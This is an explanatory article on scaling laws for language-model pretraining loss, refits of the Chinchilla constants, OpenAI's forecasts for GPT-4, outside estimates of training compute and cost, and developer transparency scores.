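# Returns to training compute since GPT-4: what loss curves show and what developers disclose

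## Loss, compute and the power laws fitted from 2020 to 2022

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set them by training the network in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and code, which produces the base model. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on examples and applying reinforcement learning.

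The more computation a developer uses in pretraining, the better the base model predicts text. This improvement follows a curve, called a scaling law, that is smooth enough for developers to forecast the results of large, expensive runs from small, cheap ones. Developers rely on these forecasts because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once. OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast how well GPT-4, its flagship model of March 2023, would predict text. Since then, it has been unclear whether the curve continues past GPT-4 and whether the remaining gains are worth their price. Both questions depend on a few constants that three papers estimated between 2020 and 2024.

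### Pretraining and loss

Pretraining starts with software that cuts text into tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used 20.3 million documents that people had linked to on Reddit, or about 23 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. At each position in the text, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The document already contains the true next token, so nobody has to label the data. The software converts the probability the network gave that token into a penalty. It then uses backpropagation to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the penalty, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. A standard run repeated this step 250,000 times, each time on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

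The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss (also log-perplexity) is its average over all the tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

As a model reads the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", with each word counted as one token, it might give the following probabilities to the words after "The".

| Next token | Probability | Penalty |
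|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| France | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The penalties sum to 8.62, so the loss is 8.62 / 5, or about 1.72 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{1.72} \approx 5.6$. The model's average uncertainty is therefore equivalent to a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens.

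Training can nearly eliminate the small penalty at the end of the table, but not the two large ones. After "The capital of", a writer could name Spain or Peru, so even a perfect predictor that had the exact frequency of each country would incur a large penalty at that word. The average of these unavoidable penalties is the irreducible loss, or floor, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France can push the 0.105 penalty for "Paris" close to zero. The reducible loss is the total loss minus the floor, and it is the only part that training can lower.

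Researchers normally measure loss on text kept out of training, because a network could otherwise score well by memorising (Hanada 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The distinction between held-out and training text matters less for runs that go through their text only once, since every token is then new to the network. The choice of text and tokenizer matters much more, so a loss of 1.9 on one corpus and 2.1 on another does not show which model is better.

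### Counting compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and training compute is the total number of them in a run. A rule of thumb gives the total. For each token the network uses nearly every parameter once, multiplying it by an incoming number and adding the product to a running sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter. Backpropagation costs about twice as much again, so four more. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens,

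$$C \approx 6ND.$$

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which works out to $3.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly 60 times as much.

The $6ND$ rule ignores the part of a model's arithmetic that grows with the length of the text it reads at once, but this seems to cause little error. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports operation counts for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the totals are between 0.99 and 1.10 times $6ND$.

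### The law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They varied one thing at a time. The shape of the network turned out to matter little: a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Size, data and compute mattered a lot, and each followed a power law when the other two were plentiful:

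$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The third formula measures compute in petaflop-days, units of $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOP, and assumes that the developer uses it in the best way. The power on the right is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.050, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050} = 0.891$, a fall of 10.9%. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the measured points followed it over many orders of magnitude.

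These formulas have no floor, or minimum loss above zero. Extrapolated far enough, the third one predicts a loss of zero, which would require a model that always knows the next word. The paper acknowledges this and shows that its laws eventually contradict each other, because the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for the number of tokens such a run would use. The contradiction appears at about $10^4$ petaflop-days, or $8.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, at a loss of about 1.7, though this point could be ten times higher or lower. The paper predicted that its laws would break down at or before that point. It also suggested that as loss approaches a floor, the remaining distance to it would be a better measure of progress than the loss itself. Two years later the field adopted a law based on that distance.

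### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the runs in three ways.

First they took models of fixed sizes, trained each for four different lengths, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Next they fixed nine compute budgets, from $6\times10^{18}$ to $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, and tried many model sizes at each. Too small a model wastes the budget on tokens it cannot absorb, too large a model sees too few, and the losses trace a valley whose bottom marks the best size. Lastly they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

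$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

All three analyses found that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases. For a tenfold increase in compute, that means about 3.2 times more of each, whereas the 2020 paper had implied a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. DeepMind tested the new finding against Gopher, its own model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. It used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered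 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and the formula has been called the Chinchilla law ever since. A training run is compute-optimal if it divides its compute between model size and text so as to reach the lowest loss. By this standard, GPT-3 and its contemporaries were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the large disagreement between the two groups to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Training works best when the rate shrinks on a schedule that ends when the run ends. The 2020 experiments used one schedule for every run, so a loss measured partway through, before the rate had come down, was higher than a run planned for that length would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had under 100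 million parameters and that the curve bends slightly as models grow, so a fit to small models gives a somewhat different trend from a fit to large ones.

Later work attributes some of the discrepancy to how parameters are counted. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced it by including or excluding the embedding table. That table is a large share of a tiny model and a trivial share of a huge one, so leaving it out changes the slope of the fitted line. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), reviewing earlier replications in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also point to the length of the warm-up at the start of training and the tuning of settings at each scale. All of these affect small models most, which is a problem for a method that uses small models to learn about large ones.

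### The refit of 2024

The third analysis's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two analyses, and Chinchilla itself, had about 20. To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered DeepMind's unpublished raw data from a figure in DeepMind's paper. They read each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour, which gave them 245 runs. They excluded five outliers with very little text for their size and fitted the same formula to the rest, obtaining $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

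"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" (2024) refit the loss formula from the 2022 Chinchilla paper. It raised the estimated floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, from 1.69 to 1.82, and the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. With the new constants, the compute-optimal ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with the Chinchilla paper's other two analyses.

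One cause was rounding. The original paper's source file has $\beta = 0.2849$, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger cause was a mistake in the fitting code, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

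The same mistake produced confidence intervals so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated they would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reanalyzes the same figure with a more exact method. It puts the exponent for model size at about 0.50, in line with equal growth, with an interval more than forty times wider than the one originally reported. The practical advice therefore still holds, but the estimates of the floor and the exponents, which are needed to forecast returns to compute, have changed.

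### The compute-optimal exponent

The Chinchilla law has two inputs, and a forecaster usually has only one, the compute. To get from one to the other, hold compute fixed and choose the best division. Write $K = C/6$, so that $D = K/N$. The reducible loss is then

$$R(N) = A N^{-\alpha} + B K^{-\beta} N^{\beta}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B K^{-\beta} N^{\beta}$, and therefore

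$$N = G K^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D = G^{-1} K^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Put these back into the law. The size term is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ and the data term to $D^{-\beta}$, and both turn out proportional to $K$ raised to the same power:

$$L(C) = E + \text{constant}\times C^{-b}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

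The published constants give $b = 0.154$ and the refit gives $b = 0.178$. Both are roughly half the size of $\alpha$ or $\beta$, because added compute has to be split between a larger model and more training text. Under the refit, halving the reducible loss requires a model 7.3 times as large and 6.7 times as much text, which multiplies to about 49 times the compute. Under the published constants, it requires about 91 times the compute.

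### Ten times GPT-4's compute

The table extends the laws to $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, the size of GPT-4's training run, and then to ten times that compute. With the refit, $K = 3.33\times10^{24}$ and $G = 0.120$ at GPT-4's compute, so the best model has 445 billion parameters and is trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.0428 and its data term is 0.0407, which gives a reducible loss of 0.0835. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.178} = 0.663$, lowering it to 0.0554. The floor stays at 1.8172. The rest of the table repeats this calculation with the other constants.

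| Law | Best model at $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published constants | 160 billion parameters, 20.9 trillion tokens | 0.1396 → 0.0981 | 1.830 → 1.788 | 2.3% |
| Chinchilla, unrounded constants | 204 billion parameters, 16.4 trillion tokens | 0.1299 → 0.0909 | 1.823 → 1.784 | 2.1% |
| Refit of 2024 | 445 billion parameters, 7.5 trillion tokens | 0.0835 → 0.0554 | 1.901 → 1.873 | 1.5% |
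| Law of 2020 | – | no floor | 1.433 → 1.277 | 10.9% |

These figures don't estimate GPT-4's actual loss, because the constants were fitted to DeepMind's text and tokenizer under 2022 training methods, and the last row uses a different corpus. The proportions are more useful. On any version of the Chinchilla law, only 4 to 8% of the loss remaining after a run of GPT-4's size is reducible, and ten times the compute removes about a third of that. The same improvement can therefore be reported as about 2% of total loss or about 30% of reducible loss, and people arguing about diminishing returns don't always say which they mean.

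Despite the 10.9% in the last row, the two laws nearly agree within the range where both groups had data. On logarithmic axes, a loss curve with a floor flattens as it approaches that floor. Under the refit constants, the slope of the total loss is 0.068 at $10^{19}$ FLOP, 0.051 at $10^{20}$ and 0.038 at $10^{21}$, so a straight line of slope 0.050 summarizes that stretch well. At $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP the slope has dropped to 0.008, while the straight line's is still 0.050. That is more than twenty times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected the straight line to fail. Barkeshli and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments, where leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. An exponent of 0.05 for total loss and one of 0.18 for reducible loss are different quantities, and confusing them can easily make a forecast badly wrong.

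### What a power law promises

If the law holds, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, a third under the refit, no matter how much compute has already been used. The absolute gains therefore shrink. From GPT-4's scale, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.028, the second by 0.019 and the third by 0.012, and each requires ten times as much compute as the one before. The same law produces a flattening curve when total loss is plotted against spending and a straight line when reducible loss is plotted on logarithmic axes. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), a study of bias in the method of fixed budgets, notes that eventually the irreducible loss makes up practically all of the total, and how a developer divides the compute hardly matters.

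Nobody has derived these laws from first principles in a way that would settle where they stop. The 2020 paper acknowledged this and said that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust them. One popular partial explanation traces the power law in the loss to power laws in language, such as the steep drop in frequency from common words to rare ones. Barkeshli and colleagues cast doubt on whether that is the full explanation. They trained small models on random walks over random graphs, data with no power law in it, and the loss still fell as a power law. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a description of a particular regime, not a theorem. That seems right, since there is good reason to trust the law over the range where people have checked it, but it has to be checked again each time someone goes further.

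The table above includes $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which is nearly 7,000 times the largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets, $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP. Even Chinchilla, the one large run that tested the advice, used only about a thirtieth of GPT-4's compute.

### How far to trust a fit

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general rule that forecast error grows with the logarithm of the distance from the last data point. Having to estimate the floor increases the error further, because a low floor with a small exponent can produce almost the same curve over the fitted range as a high floor with a large exponent. The original Chinchilla constants and the refit are such a pair. The refit's standard error on the floor is 0.03, slightly more than the total reduction in loss from multiplying GPT-4's compute by ten.

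In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard recipe to fit the five-constant law to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at up to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 on one dataset and up to 146 on another. Some of this difference comes from poor optimization, since the standard recipe's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the best possible. But better optimization does not eliminate the problem, because on artificial data, two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

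Those factors matter a lot for some forecasts and little for others. The curve is nearly flat at high compute, so a small error in loss becomes an enormous error in the compute needed to reach it. With the unrounded original constants, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP. With the refit's constants, it takes $3.8\times10^{27}$, over 600 times more, even though the two fits use mostly the same training runs. The predictions are much closer for the drop in loss when compute goes from $2\times10^{25}$ to $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 0.039 with the original constants and 0.028 with the refit's. A forecaster can therefore make a useful estimate of the gain from the next tenfold increase, but predicting the compute at which a model will reach a particular loss is close to guesswork unless the fit includes runs much nearer to the target.

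The formula may also have the wrong shape. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a study of optimizers, found that a single power law predicted too low a loss at small scales and too high a loss at large ones. The sum of two power laws, one steep and one gradual, fit the data better, and it lowered the estimated floor from 1.042 to 0.106. If the second figure were close to correct, most of the loss at large scale would still be reducible, and the table above would be far too pessimistic. These results come from one set of runs, and a floor estimated from losses so far above it deserves little confidence, whether the estimate is high or low. But they do show that the estimate depends partly on the choice of formula. Barkeshli and colleagues criticize the Chinchilla form more strongly, finding that it often fits worse than the alternatives and has little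 theory behind it.

The fitted constants also depend on how the runs are designed. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares runs in which model size and the amount of text grow in lockstep with runs in which they vary separately. On Wikipedia text, one design gave about 4.3 million for the constant $A$ and the other gave 239. When model size and text always grow together, the fit cannot reliably separate their effects. The same paper's fitted floors range from 1.37 on one corpus to 2.40 on another, because a floor is specific to a body of text and a tokenizer and is not a general limit on machines.

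A scaling law describes the best loss attainable at each scale, so badly tuned runs can hide it. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the number of configurations they tried at each scale. With 4 or 16 configurations, no usable law appeared. With 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings. A single disappointing run is therefore weak evidence against a scaling law, because poor settings may have raised its loss above the curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed the literature and found that the choice of equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions.

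The runs behind the Chinchilla law used less than one full pass through their training text, so they never ran out of new material. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, object that the laws in use were calibrated only for that situation, which is hard to maintain at larger scales. At $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP, the refit calls for about 23 trillion tokens and the unrounded original for about 57 trillion, compared with the 1.4 trillion used for Chinchilla. By 2024, people in the field were openly asking where so much text would come from.

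## GPT-4 in 2023: a loss predicted in advance and a training run kept secret

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published with the model in March 2023, tested the scaling law at a larger scale than any earlier paper had reached. In one graph, a curve fitted to much smaller models passes through GPT-4's final loss. This shows that the law held up to the amount of compute used for GPT-4, but the report doesn't disclose that amount and says almost nothing else about how OpenAI trained the model. Any outside estimate of the returns past GPT-4 therefore has to begin with a guess at its training compute.

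### Forecasting the loss

A developer can tune a small model by training it dozens of times with different settings. OpenAI could not do this at GPT-4's size, so it built training methods that behave predictably at every scale and did its tuning on small models. Forecasting the final loss was a way to check that this had worked. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same methods, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this formula to their losses:

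$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $c$ is the floor and $b$ is the negative of the scaling exponent, so the formula has the same form as the compute-optimal Chinchilla law. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using partial results from that run, and the final loss fell on the curve.

The test text came from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Most other test text is suspect for a model trained on much of the public internet, because the training set may contain near-copies of it. OpenAI staff give this reason in remarks quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, where they say the codebase is still their best held-out text because they know it has not circulated publicly.

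The forecast extrapolated across a factor of about 10,000 in compute. If GPT-4 used about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, the largest of the small runs used about $2\times10^{21}$, a little less than the largest of the nine fixed budgets in the Chinchilla experiments. Under the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law, reducible loss falls by about 80% between those two points. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the refit's constants were estimated from models trained on different text. Still, with a drop that large, the forecast would probably have been visibly wrong if the scaling law had started to fail within that range.

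That makes the graph good evidence for the law up to GPT-4, with some gaps. OpenAI did not publish $a$, $b$ or $c$. It described the forecast's accuracy as high without giving a figure, and it scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. This was also a single forecast, and OpenAI would have had less reason to publish the graph if the forecast had failed.

The graph provides no evidence about models larger than GPT-4, its last point. Extending the curve requires the floor and the exponent, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's work on published training runs showed how far equally good fits can diverge beyond the data. OpenAI could reduce its uncertainty by adding GPT-4 to the fit, but nobody else had the losses or compute figures to do so.

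### Forecasting coding ability

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to usefulness than loss. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, each of which asks for a Python function that must pass a set of tests. A model that solves a problem in 30 of 100 attempts has a pass rate of 0.3 on it. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate approximately followed a power law:

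$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over a set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The left side is zero for a model that solves every problem on every attempt, and it grows as the model fails more often. In a hypothetical example where $k$ is 0.1 and a small model's typical pass rate is 0.1, the left side is 2.30. A thousand times more compute would halve it to 1.15, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 0.32.

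OpenAI based this forecast on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before the run. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the report's graph. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

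The excluded problems limit the forecast more than that one miss does. The law averages the logarithms of pass rates, and zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model in the series solved at least once, given enough attempts. The method can therefore predict how much better a large model will be at tasks that small models already manage occasionally, but not whether it will do something no small model does at all, which is often what people most want to know before a big run.

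OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest that collected problems on which larger models do worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for more abilities before future large runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

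### What OpenAI withheld

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and number of training tokens, so anyone could estimate the training compute from their product. For GPT-4, it disclosed that the model was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, that the training data included public and licensed material, and that fine-tuning used reinforcement learning from human feedback. It withheld further details of the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, the training compute, how it built the dataset and the training method.

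OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding details. It also said it would share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. A few facts about the training data still appeared in notes to the benchmark results. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally entered the training set, so OpenAI left that benchmark out of its reported results. OpenAI had deliberately included some practice problems from GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics.

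### Chips, time and utilisation

A large training run is hard to hide completely. It occupies thousands of chips for months, and afterwards customers can time the model's answers. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI models, has turned such clues into a standard procedure. One method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* works from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{utilisation}$$

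Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into training arithmetic. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts GPT-4's training run at about 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, with a combined peak of $6.28\times10^{18}$ FLOP per second. At full speed, the cluster could have performed $5.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP in 95 days, so Patel and Nishball's total of $2.15\times10^{25}$ FLOP implies a utilisation of about 42%. At 30% the total would have been $1.5\times10^{25}$, and at 50% it would have been $2.6\times10^{25}$. Other unconfirmed accounts give 25,000 chips and a utilisation of 32 to 36%, which leads to nearly the same total.

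### Parameters and tokens

Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly when it can, using $C \approx 6ND$, because this avoids having to guess the utilisation. For GPT-4 the rule needs an adjustment. According to the accounts in circulation, GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a network that contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. $N$ must then be the number of active parameters, the ones that take part in processing a given token. Unconfirmed figures put this at 280 billion out of 1.8 trillion, and put the training text at 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The product is

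$$6 \times (2.8\times10^{11}) \times (1.3\times10^{13}) = 2.2\times10^{25}.$$

Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would have given $1.4\times10^{26}$, more than six times too much.

The two methods agree closely, but the agreement is weaker confirmation because their inputs may not be independent. The figures for chips, parameters and tokens have circulated together, and whoever first compiled them may have calculated some from the others.

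Developers that publish all the inputs allow a better check. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that it pretrained its December 2024 model V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. The parameter and token counts give $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Dividing that by the chip-hours gives an average speed of about 35% of the H800's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, which is well inside the usual range, so the methods work when the inputs are right.

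### Price, speed and benchmark scores

Outsiders can learn something about a model's size from how fast it generates text. The chips must read every active parameter from memory to produce each token. A trillion active parameters at two bytes each occupy two terabytes. Generating 33 tokens a second, enough for a very fast reader, therefore means moving 66 terabytes a second, while eight of Nvidia's H100 chips together can move about 27.

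Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, used this reasoning to put the practical limit for such a machine at roughly 300 billion parameters if the model uses all of them for every token. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100s, for 6 cents per 1,000 tokens. Patel and Wong already believed from their sources that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, so they concluded that it used only some of them for each token. Speed and price can thus put a rough ceiling on the active parameters, but calculating the training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which has to come from another source.

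For models with even less public information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek's V2 model was 4.6 times the true figure.

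This method has a worse problem for anyone studying returns to compute, because it assumes the relationship between compute and scores that they are trying to measure. If the next tenfold increase in compute improved scores less than the last, the method would underestimate how much compute a frontier model had used. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any analysis of how scores depend on compute.

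Estimates of the training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's list of large models gives $6.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, a figure inferred from benchmark scores. For a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona. At 40% utilisation, those ranges give about $1.2\times10^{26}$ to $5.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP, or two to nine times the first estimate. GPT-4.5's scores look disappointing if the highest figure is right, because the increase in compute over GPT-4 would then be large rather than modest.

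### Attempts to work backwards from the loss

The least successful guesses were based on the loss graph itself. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied the 2020 scaling law to it, assuming that code and ordinary language are about equally hard to predict, and estimated that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. A run of that size would take $2.9\times10^{27}$ FLOP, more than 130 times the SemiAnalysis figure. Code is usually much more predictable than prose, so the assumption made a low loss on code look like evidence of a gigantic model.

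*Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads the graph as a loss of about 1.2 bits per word and converts this to 1.73 nats, which the author called much lower than the predicted 1.87. The post divided by 0.693 when it should have multiplied. The correct figure is 0.83 nats, so the gap from the prediction was about seven times as wide as the author thought. The author also guessed that GPT-4 had 300 to 500 billion parameters. The highest of these outside guesses is more than fifty times the lowest, though both came from people who had read OpenAI's report closely.

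### What the run cost

Estimates of GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $800 million, mainly because they measure different things. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that buying the hardware cost $800 million. The chips kept most of their value after the run, so the paper also gives a $40 million estimate that counts only electricity and the value the hardware lost during training. Across the models studied, estimates from cloud rental prices were on average about twice as high as those made with this second method.

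*Report on Frontier Model Training* instead uses company accounts, including leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, and estimates that GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars. That is closer to the cost of the whole project, which includes the many experimental models a developer trains and the attempts it abandons before the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. They based this range on the few projects that had published enough detail, which did not include GPT-4.

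### How wrong the estimates could be

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by confidence. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware and duration come from second-hand reporting. Taken literally, a factor of 31 would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from $7\times10^{23}$ to $6.5\times10^{26}$ FLOP.

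That is probably too pessimistic about the compute, because the label reflects whichever of a model's compute, size and data is least certain. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in an article on a simulation of training hardware that Epoch AI put GPT-4 between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$. If the leaks are roughly right, the true figure is likely within a factor of two of $2\times10^{25}$, but OpenAI has published nothing that would reveal an error in them.

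Measuring returns requires comparing two models, which makes these errors larger. Suppose the best estimates put a new model's compute at ten times GPT-4's, and each estimate has an independent 90% range of a factor of 3 in either direction. The errors combine to a factor of about 4.7 ($3^{\sqrt{2}}$), so the 90% range for the real increase runs from about twofold to 47-fold. If each range is a factor of 10, the combined factor is 26, and the new model may have used less compute than GPT-4.

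### Disclosure after GPT-4

Other leading developers soon adopted OpenAI's policy. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had used at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, but it rated its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Another 22 models might have reached that threshold, but too little information was available to tell.

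Developers had published a parameter count and a token count for most of the nine models. The best documented was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 with its weights (the trained parameters) open to download. Meta stated that it had trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens using $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and the $6ND$ rule gives the same figure. That is probably nearly twice the compute used for GPT-4, but OpenAI published no such figures for GPT-4.

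Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee this much disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its next flagship. Google was so late with the documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked about the company's earlier promises.

The most systematic record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades them on 100 yes-or-no questions. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), graded 13 companies on their flagship models. The table shows the percentage of available points that ten of them earned in the three areas that matter most for estimating a training run.

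| Company and model | Compute | How it acquired data | Size and make-up of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 100 | 58 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44 | 17 | 20 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22 | 33 | 20 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 11 | 17 | 20 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11 | 33 | 0 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 11 | 17 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
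| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 26 | 31 | 15 |

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, were the only companies to disclose the compute of their final training run. They account for most of the average in the first column, which would be 12 without them. Google, Alibaba, Amazon and xAI each earned one point in that column, for naming the company that provided the computers. Wan and colleagues also observed that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

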